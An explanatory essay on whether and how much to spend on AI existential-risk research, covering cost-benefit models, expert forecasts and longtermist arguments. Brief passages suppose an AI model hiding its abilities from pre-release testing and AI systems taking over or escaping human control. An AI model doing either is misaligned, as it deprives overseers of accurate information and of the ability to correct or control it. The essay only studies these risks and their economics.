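The board seat also had mixed results. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. Directors who cared about safety had formal power over the company but could not uphold their decision once staff and investors opposed it.

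In the 2026 debate about grantmakers, one commenter wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong. That judgement may be right, but OpenAI would probably have found other money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, over thirty times the size of the grant. Still, even very little acceleration would make the grant a mistake. At the rate in the table's first row, $30 million of ordinary safety research lowers the risk by about 5 in a million. If the grant raised the risk by more than that, and the board seat achieved nothing, the grant did more harm than the same amount of safety research does good.

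Nobody can estimate the effect of one grant that precisely. Open Philanthropy knew about part of this difficulty before it made the grant. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, concluded that whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk depends on inputs that are very hard to estimate. A funder can avoid some of the problem by paying for a specific safety project instead of a laboratory's general budget, but the laboratory may then move its own safety money to something else.

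### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Some sceptics accept that AI could be dangerous but think research aimed at superintelligence is the wrong way to spend money on reducing the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out two versions of this view. One, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the claim that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance and weak regulation. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and society already has other reasons to reduce them, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios in which an AI system takes over.

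Swoboda and colleagues accept that dealing with human failings would lower many serious risks from AI, but find the conclusion unconvincing. Separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call that a human failing too, but if every bad outcome counts as one, the first premise is no help in deciding what to do. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough, and argue that humanity may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligent system. Their main objection is that society could work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time.

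That objection works better for society than for a donor, who can spend each dollar only once. A sceptic could reply that better regulators and more careful companies would reduce many dangers, including some nobody has thought of, while a study of superintelligence helps only if such a system appears. The stronger answer to the sceptic is that general improvements often depend on the specialised research. For example, a law requiring companies to test a model before release does little good if nobody can tell whether the model is hiding its abilities.

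According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns politicians' attention to future systems, all to the detriment of people whom AI harms now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They think ChatGPT explains the growth in investment better than talk of extinction does. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check these examples.

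The examples mostly concern public attention and legislation, which can grow for both subjects at once. The argument about money is harder to dismiss. A grant to audit software that decides who gets welfare payments can have results that the funder can check within a year or two, such as how many people recover payments they were wrongly denied. The funder can't check in this way whether a grant helped prevent extinction. A donor who doubts that anyone can estimate tractability even within a factor of a thousand can reasonably prefer the audit, whatever its effect on the public debate. The case for AI risk research has to be that even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth more than a result the donor can verify.

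## How much people alive today should pay for a lower risk

Governments put prices on small reductions in the risk of death from causes such as road accidents. Preventing extinction has no market price, so economists have used those prices to estimate what people should pay for their own safety from AI, without counting anyone not yet born. The answers range from nothing to most of what people consume.

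### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount policymakers use to value preventing one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. Or they can look at behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers get for servicing nuclear reactors. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

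A 1% risk is a hundred times as large as a 1 in 10,000 risk, so avoiding it should be worth a hundred times as much, or $100,000 per person. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. People could still afford it over twenty years, at $5,000 a year. But the evidence comes from much smaller risks, and people who had already given up a lot of income would be less willing to give up more.

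### Jones's model

The best-known application to AI is by Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, which is anything that lowers the risk from AI. The risk includes terrorists using AI to design a virus as well as AI systems acting on their own. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

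*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of life for someone who survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person should keep moving money into mitigation until the next dollar would do as much good as consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this condition becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of life

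The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. At that value, 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, which comes to about 180 years at $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones takes as a rough minimum for the share of GDP to spend.

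His elasticity is a guess, but it is close to those implied by other people's guesses. Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk, which implies an elasticity of about 0.014. Hazem guessed 5%, which implies about 0.07.

For more exact results, Jones specifies how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1%. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk, and he sets φ at half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. The parameter α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, and he sets it so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, bringing the total risk down to 0.75%. The table shows the best level of spending in this baseline case and when he changes one assumption at a time.

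| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
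| Some value for future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For the last row, Jones adds the value of future people's lives to *V*. He counts only as many future people as there are people alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life. This triples *V* and nearly doubles the best level of spending.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because even the first dollar of mitigation was worth less than a dollar of consumption. In the baseline case, the best level falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

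### A mismatch of units

These shares of GDP are too high for the risks that Jones assumes. He calculates that removing all the avoidable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth only 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 158% of a year's GDP in total.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model. It counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Counting the full cost changes the best level of spending as much as dividing the risk by ten would. So 15.8% of GDP is the best level for an initial risk of 10%, and 8.3% is the best level for 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best level is zero, as it is for any initial risk below about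 2.4%. Including Jones's term for future generations lowers that threshold to about 0.8%. In most of his main simulations, the best level of spending would also be zero.

The same correction lowers the rough estimate of 1.8%, but not to zero. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person for the whole period. Over ten years, that is $100 per person per year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States, which is 60 times what AI risk grantmakers gave in 2025.

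The rough estimate supports large spending and the corrected baseline supports none because they assume different returns on the first dollars spent. In the baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million. If each doubling of spending instead removes 1% of the risk, going from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers a 1% risk by 1 in 10,000, about 800 times as much. No data support the assumption that a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and the 1% per doubling is also a guess. Someone who thinks the first few billion dollars would pay for unusually good research can reject Jones's percentages and still favour a much larger budget.

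### Why the result is not a research budget

In the model, mitigation can be anything that lowers the risk but reduces consumption. If a government slowed economic growth by delaying a powerful AI system, the lost income would count as mitigation even if nobody hired a researcher. Gan quantifies one such trade-off, in which an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In his scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Much of the loss falls on people who use AI and would not appear in any research budget.

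Some readers have nevertheless treated Jones's result as a research budget. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) interprets it as a recommendation that the United States spend 1% to 8% of GDP on AI safety. The post gives this as roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion. Even $290 billion would pay for nearly a million researchers at $300,000 each, in a field that has a few thousand.

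Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP while responding to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and he argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile for a risk at least as large. But lost output is different from spending, because the income that owners and staff lose when a restaurant closes doesn't fund vaccines or research. People who stayed at home also protected themselves immediately, while someone who pays for AI risk research hardly changes their own risk. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

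In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% mortality rate. That estimate also relies on the value of a statistical life, so it does not independently confirm the result for AI.

### Paying for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers by asking what people would give up to remove the danger completely. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. In their scenario, AI takes over the economy and raises growth to 30% a year, and a planner acting on behalf of humanity discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction a century later.

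Growth makes this sacrifice less extreme than it sounds. If consumption grew by 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% of it would regain their original standard of living within about eight years. The 87.5% is also what people would pay to eliminate the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner do not model how spending lowers the risk, so the figure is the most that safety could be worth, rather than the right budget for research that might fail.

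They nonetheless call underinvestment in AI safety and alignment research "colossal", comparing against estimates of $50 million in spending in 2020 and 400 people working in the field in 2022. Grantmakers alone gave more than eleven times that $50 million in 2025. A large gap remains, but its size depends on what the additional research would achieve.

The model also gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in return for rapid growth. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, this is 0.28%. The maximum rises to 45% if extra consumption loses value more slowly as people get richer, and falls to about 1 in 87,000 if extra consumption loses value faster. They consider all three settings reasonable.

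The 0.28% also depends on the minimum consumption needed to stay alive, below which life has no value in the model. The model's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this minimum, so for someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. The amount worth paying to avoid a 10% risk would change much less, from 87.5% of consumption to 75%.

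*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection to work like Jones's. It argues that such models assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what the system would gain by harming or helping them. If some of these systems would have reason to leave people alone, the risk is lower than the models assume, but the value of removing each percentage point of it would stay the same.

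### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start from a specific package of policies and consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century mainly from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

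Their package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit would exceed the cost even without counting future generations.

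These assumptions are deliberately cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. But even the reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

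AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the package's $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest is for biological threats, including about $122 billion for a network that would look for dangerous microbes in rivers and wastewater. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI part is worth its cost.

The same method can test that part separately. If 0.1 percentage points are worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Work on AI meets this standard under most guesses by people in the field about how effective the research is, though not under the most pessimistic ones. Spread over ten years, $10 billion is $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

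A commenter on the online forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* pointed out that some parts of the package could fail the test even if the whole passes. For example, if the better half costs $200 billion and provides 80% of the $646 billion benefit, the other half would also cost $200 billion but return only $129 billion, so a government should fund only the first half. Shulman and Thornley agreed that this was important and that a more detailed analysis would have to address it.

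Shulman and Thornley also had to defend leaving out the long-run future, since another reader thought advocates should appeal to the interests of both present and future people. They think that a policy based on the full value of all future lives would require sacrifices that voters would reject. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments could adopt it.

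### How likely a catastrophe is

The figures economists most often use come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each given to a different group of respondents.

| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
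|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The higher answers for loss of control suggest that wording affected the results. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Only 15% of those invited took the 2023 survey, and expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the survey ran again in 2024, but the 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025.

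The choice between the median and the mean also matters. In a cost-benefit calculation, the expected loss is proportional to the risk, so someone who gives every respondent's view equal weight should use the mean. For the first question, the mean is 16.2% and the median is 5%, so using the mean makes safety more than three times as valuable.

The newest expert forecasts, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The chance was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030.

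Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts forecast a 1% chance by 2030, and a 5% chance by 2050, of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If the risk grows steadily between those dates, it reaches about 2% by 2036. That is just below the 2.4% at which any spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's corrected baseline, and he assumes extinction, which would be worse than the disaster the experts considered. For experts who expect more danger in the next ten years, the same model would give a positive budget.

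Forecasts differ partly because they define the danger differently. Strong forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at about 2%. The tournament's lead researcher explains the second question in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but people who think the danger is small are less likely to choose that work.

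AI models' estimates vary much less than experts' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to one of the survey's questions, and the middle 90% of them were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This narrow range is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk.

Forecasters' risk estimates can also differ enormously because moderate disagreements about each step multiply. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into steps: AI becomes able to do all human work, it takes over important decisions, and its goals either are wrong from the start or go wrong later and cannot be corrected. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance gets a total risk of about 19%. Someone who gives the first a 20% chance and the others 10% each gets 0.38%, about a fiftieth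 as much.

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found AI experts similarly divided between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Familiarity with the arguments for AI risk explained part of that disagreement. Researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates, either because the arguments persuaded them or because worried people spend more time on the subject.

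According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the experts in its 2026 survey gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, governments will pay for some mitigation later anyway, and spending now is worth less. But that protection would come too late if people could not recover from the first serious failure.

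## Counting future generations

The estimates in the last section mostly count people alive today. Extinction would also mean that future generations never exist, and they could include so many people that preventing extinction would matter more than anything else a donor could fund. Much of the case for prioritizing AI risk research over other causes depends on counting those people.

### The argument

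The argument has four premises:

1. People's lives matter equally whenever they live, and a future with more happy people is better than one with fewer.
2. Humanity's future could contain an enormous number of people.
3. Money spent now can lower the chance of losing that future, and the benefit will last.
4. The value of an uncertain benefit is its size multiplied by its probability.

If all four are true, a grant is worth the reduction in risk that it buys, multiplied by the number of future lives.

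Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied this reasoning to asteroids. He assumed that humanity would survive another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, which comes to 16 quadrillion years of life. A $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids might halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. It would then save 8 billion years of life on average, at a cost of $2.50 each.

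Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagined a population of one billion on an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10 quadrillion lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He concluded that anyone acting for the general good should try above all to avoid existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that rule even for people who put the far future first, because it finds that many other long-term projects have similar expected value.

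The fullest version comes from two philosophers at Oxford. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that effects on the far future, meaning roughly a century from now and later, are the most important feature of our actions today. They use three estimates of the number of future lives:

- The lowest is 100 trillion, or 10 billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts.
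- The middle one is a quintillion (10¹⁸), which is what a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would contribute.
- Their main estimate is a trillion trillion (10²⁴), which allows for settling other stars and for conscious computer programs.

Some evidence suggests that a long future is possible. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, based on humans having survived for at least 200,000 years. That limit does not apply to dangers that people create, including AI.

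For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, which is lower than even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

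### What a future life costs

If spending *C* lowers the risk by Δ and *N* lives are at stake, the average cost per life saved is *C*/(*N*Δ). If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and 100 trillion lives are at stake, it saves a billion lives on average, at $1 each. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 according to GiveWell. On these figures, spending on AI risk saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar.

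The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of lives. The last column shows how much $1 billion would have to lower the risk to match bednets.

| Lives at stake | Cost per life | Reduction needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive today) | $12,200 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 trillion | $1 | 1 in 400 million |
| A quintillion | A hundredth of a cent | 1 in 4 trillion |
| A trillion trillion | A ten-billionth of a dollar | 1 in 4 quintillion |

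On these inputs, AI risk research costs three times as much per life saved as bednets if only living people count. If a trillion trillion future lives also count, it costs less per life saved than bednets, even if $1 billion has only a 1 in 4 quintillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Many readers distrust this method because nobody could distinguish a project with that chance of success from one certain to fail.

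Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI, and they call neglectedness crucial to their argument. In 2025 the same funder committed about twelve times as much. If the value of the next dollar fell in proportion, a dollar spent on AI would still do more than 300 times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, assuming 100 trillion future lives. Growth in funding alone therefore cannot refute the argument.

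### If the danger continues

People who work on AI risk often think that humanity faces a high risk of extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this weakens their case. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which the risk of extinction is the same, *r*, in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the whole future is worth

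*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, that is only four centuries' worth of value.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest of the future, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

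The risk *r* cancels out because a higher *r* means more danger to remove but also a lower chance that humanity survives the centuries that follow. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

If each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20% a century, lowering this century's risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives on average. If that reduction costs $1 billion, it costs $2,000 per life, which makes AI risk research twice as cost-effective as bednets instead of 4,000 times. In this model, the future contains 100 trillion lives on average only if the risk is about 0.01% a century.

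Assuming that later centuries are more valuable adds less to the case for reducing risk than one might expect. Thorstad calculates that when *r* is 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5 times as much as this century if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5 times as much if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5 times as much if it grows with the cube.

The best reply is that the risk could fall to a low level and stay there if humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the argument if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, but it is worth only three if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries.

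Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, higher safety spending by richer societies, or space colonies would make humanity safe soon enough. For example, colonies on Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could help control the other dangers. If it could, preventing an AI catastrophe might also end the dangerous period.

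A donor does not need to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, the average cost per life is about $95, still far below that of bednets. Thorstad's model greatly reduces the advantage of AI risk research, but the advantage disappears only if the donor is nearly certain that the danger will continue or expects the money to achieve less than estimated here.

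### Effects that fade

A grant could also succeed but later stop making a difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life, assuming that saving a life costs $3,000 and is worth 30 such years. The other is reducing existential risk, for which he counts only benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

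In Tarsney's model, later events can cancel the effect of the second grant. A war or a cosmic disaster might destroy the civilisation the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out without the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place.

If the chance of such an event is a constant λ per year, the probability that the grant still makes a difference after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). When λ is 1 in 1,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. The constant chance therefore works like a discount rate, although it doesn't reflect caring less about future people.

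Tarsney considers two kinds of future. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, people spread through space in all directions, so the value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time. In a simplified version of his model, the total value of the grant is proportional to 1/λ in the first case and 1/λ⁴ in the second, so lowering λ tenfold makes the grant ten times as valuable if humanity stays on Earth and 10,000 times as valuable if it spreads through space.

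He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Suppose people will spread through space, and a donor is 99.9% sure that λ is 1 in 100 but allows a 0.1% chance that it is 1 in a million. In the simplified model, the unlikely possibility contributes ten trillion times as much expected value as the likely one.

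The difficulty of Tarsney's test is a point in favour of longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper notes that he made deliberately unfavourable assumptions about how easily money reduces the risk, how fast people could travel through space, and the number and quality of future lives.

### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a big enough benefit to a large benefit that is certain. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die.

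Bostrom's larger estimates are open to this objection. He suggests that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. A reader tried to reproduce this result in *help me understand this expected value calculation* and could not. The stated inputs give 10³⁰ lives, so Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error would not change his conclusion, which suggests that almost any numbers of this size would have led to it.

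One reply is that avoiding fanaticism also has implausible consequences. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that starts with a large benefit for certain. Each later gamble offers a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger benefit. Someone who accepts every trade ends up with a minute chance of an enormous benefit, but avoiding this means at some point turning down an arbitrarily larger benefit because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. Both choices seem unreasonable, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the question is unsettled.

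Their other reply is more useful for AI risk research, because its chances of success may not be so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people sensibly wear helmets for it. A 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe is ten times larger than that risk. But for someone who gives $10,000, the corresponding chance is 1 in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill are less sure of their answer for individuals. A donor could reply that 100,000 such gifts add up to $1 billion, much as millions of votes decide an election although each one is insignificant.

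This reply works best with the estimate of 100 trillion future lives, because that estimate does not depend on people settling space. Most of the trillion trillion lives in the main estimate come from possibilities that might be very unlikely. Someone who dislikes fanaticism can therefore accept the smaller estimate and still find AI risk research far more cost-effective than bednets.

### People who might never exist

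Many people think it is good to make people happy but not to create more happy people. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to miss the people who were never born. Beckstead, Singer and Wage note that, on this view, preventing extinction is valuable only for people who are alive today or will exist anyway. The first line of the table then roughly applies, and there bednets do better on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs.

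Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not leave the world empty. A dictator might use advanced AI to stay in power indefinitely, or an AI system might take over and create a large population of other conscious systems. Many people would think it worth making those lives better even if they saw no value in creating extra people. But this reply supports only work that would improve the lives of a population that will exist anyway, so it doesn't strengthen the case for research that prevents extinction. The AI takeover example also assumes that AI systems will be conscious, which nobody knows.

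Others reject the first premise because they think benefits matter less the later they come. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all future years together count for as much as 100 years do now. With 100 million lives a year, the future is worth 10 billion lives, and saving a life through AI risk research costs $10,000. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails even at a modest discount rate, but they reply that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. Nearly all moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% supported a rate of zero.

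### Effects nobody can foresee

Even someone who values every future life may not know how to help future people. Going to one shop instead of another can change whom a person meets and, eventually, who is born centuries later. These effects are enormous, but there is no reason to expect better effects from one shop than the other, so they cancel out in expectation. The problem is harder to dismiss when there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad effects. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have improved safety, accelerated the race to build AI, or both.

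Greaves and MacAskill say it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Even a slight advantage would be enough for the work to do as much good as bednets. Suppose $1 billion either lowers or raises the risk by 1 in 100,000, and there are 100 trillion future lives. The spending would then do as much good on average as the same amount spent on bednets if it had a 50.0125% chance of helping. But nobody can tell a 50.0125% chance from a 49.9% chance, and at 49.9% the spending would on average do eight times as much harm as bednets do good.

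Some philosophers therefore think people should use ranges of probabilities when they have so little evidence. If a donor puts the chance that a grant helps between 45% and 55%, the grant looks far better than bednets at one end of the range and disastrous at the other. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes a benefit small enough to make bednets the better choice, though they are less confident of this than of their main estimate. Their answer also does not address people whose range includes net harm.

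Estimates can differ enormously even when researchers agree on the direction of the effect. Finding the last large asteroids would cost about $1.2 billion. Assuming 100 trillion future lives, *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the cost at just under $1,800 per life, while Greaves and MacAskill's inputs give about $3.6 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that detecting the asteroid first would reduce that danger by 5%. Newberry leaves both factors out of this estimate, which explains the 2,000-fold difference. Asteroids are among the best-understood threats to humanity, so the possible error for AI must be at least as large.

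The most persuasive reply is that a donor who does not know what would help can pay someone to find out, or save the money until a good opportunity appears. A critic could defeat the argument completely only by showing that nothing people can do now will help, and that further research would almost certainly not find anything that could. This reply is a stronger case for studying the problem than for a large programme of technical work, some of which might backfire.

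### Which rankings depend on future people

The table compares the cost of saving a life with and without counting future people, assuming 100 trillion future lives. The best and worst guesses for AI come from the calculation in the tractability section, where a $3 million career lowers the risk by 1 in 2 million or 1 in 2 billion.

| Spending | Only people alive today | Including future people |
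|---|---|---|
| Bednets | $4,000 | Not estimated |
| AI risk research, better guess | $730 | 6 cents |
| AI risk research, Greaves and MacAskill's inputs | $12,200 | $1 |
| AI risk research, worst guess | $730,000 | $60 |
| Asteroid detection to date | $31,600 | $11,500 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | At least $12.5 million | $5,500 |

The asteroid figures use Newberry's estimates. The first counts deaths from impacts too small to cause extinction, and the second adds the future lives lost in larger impacts. For pandemics, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) considers spending $250 billion. The first pandemic figure is a best-case estimate for preventing disasters that kill up to 100,000 people, and the second uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the risk of extinction.

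AI risk research ranks above bednets in all three rows if future people count, but otherwise only if $1 billion lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 33,000. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* similarly argues that giving AI safety strong priority probably requires some concern for future generations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to bednets because it leaves out any long-run benefits from the lives they save. Greaves and MacAskill think bednets could also be the best way to improve the far future, though they consider this unlikely.

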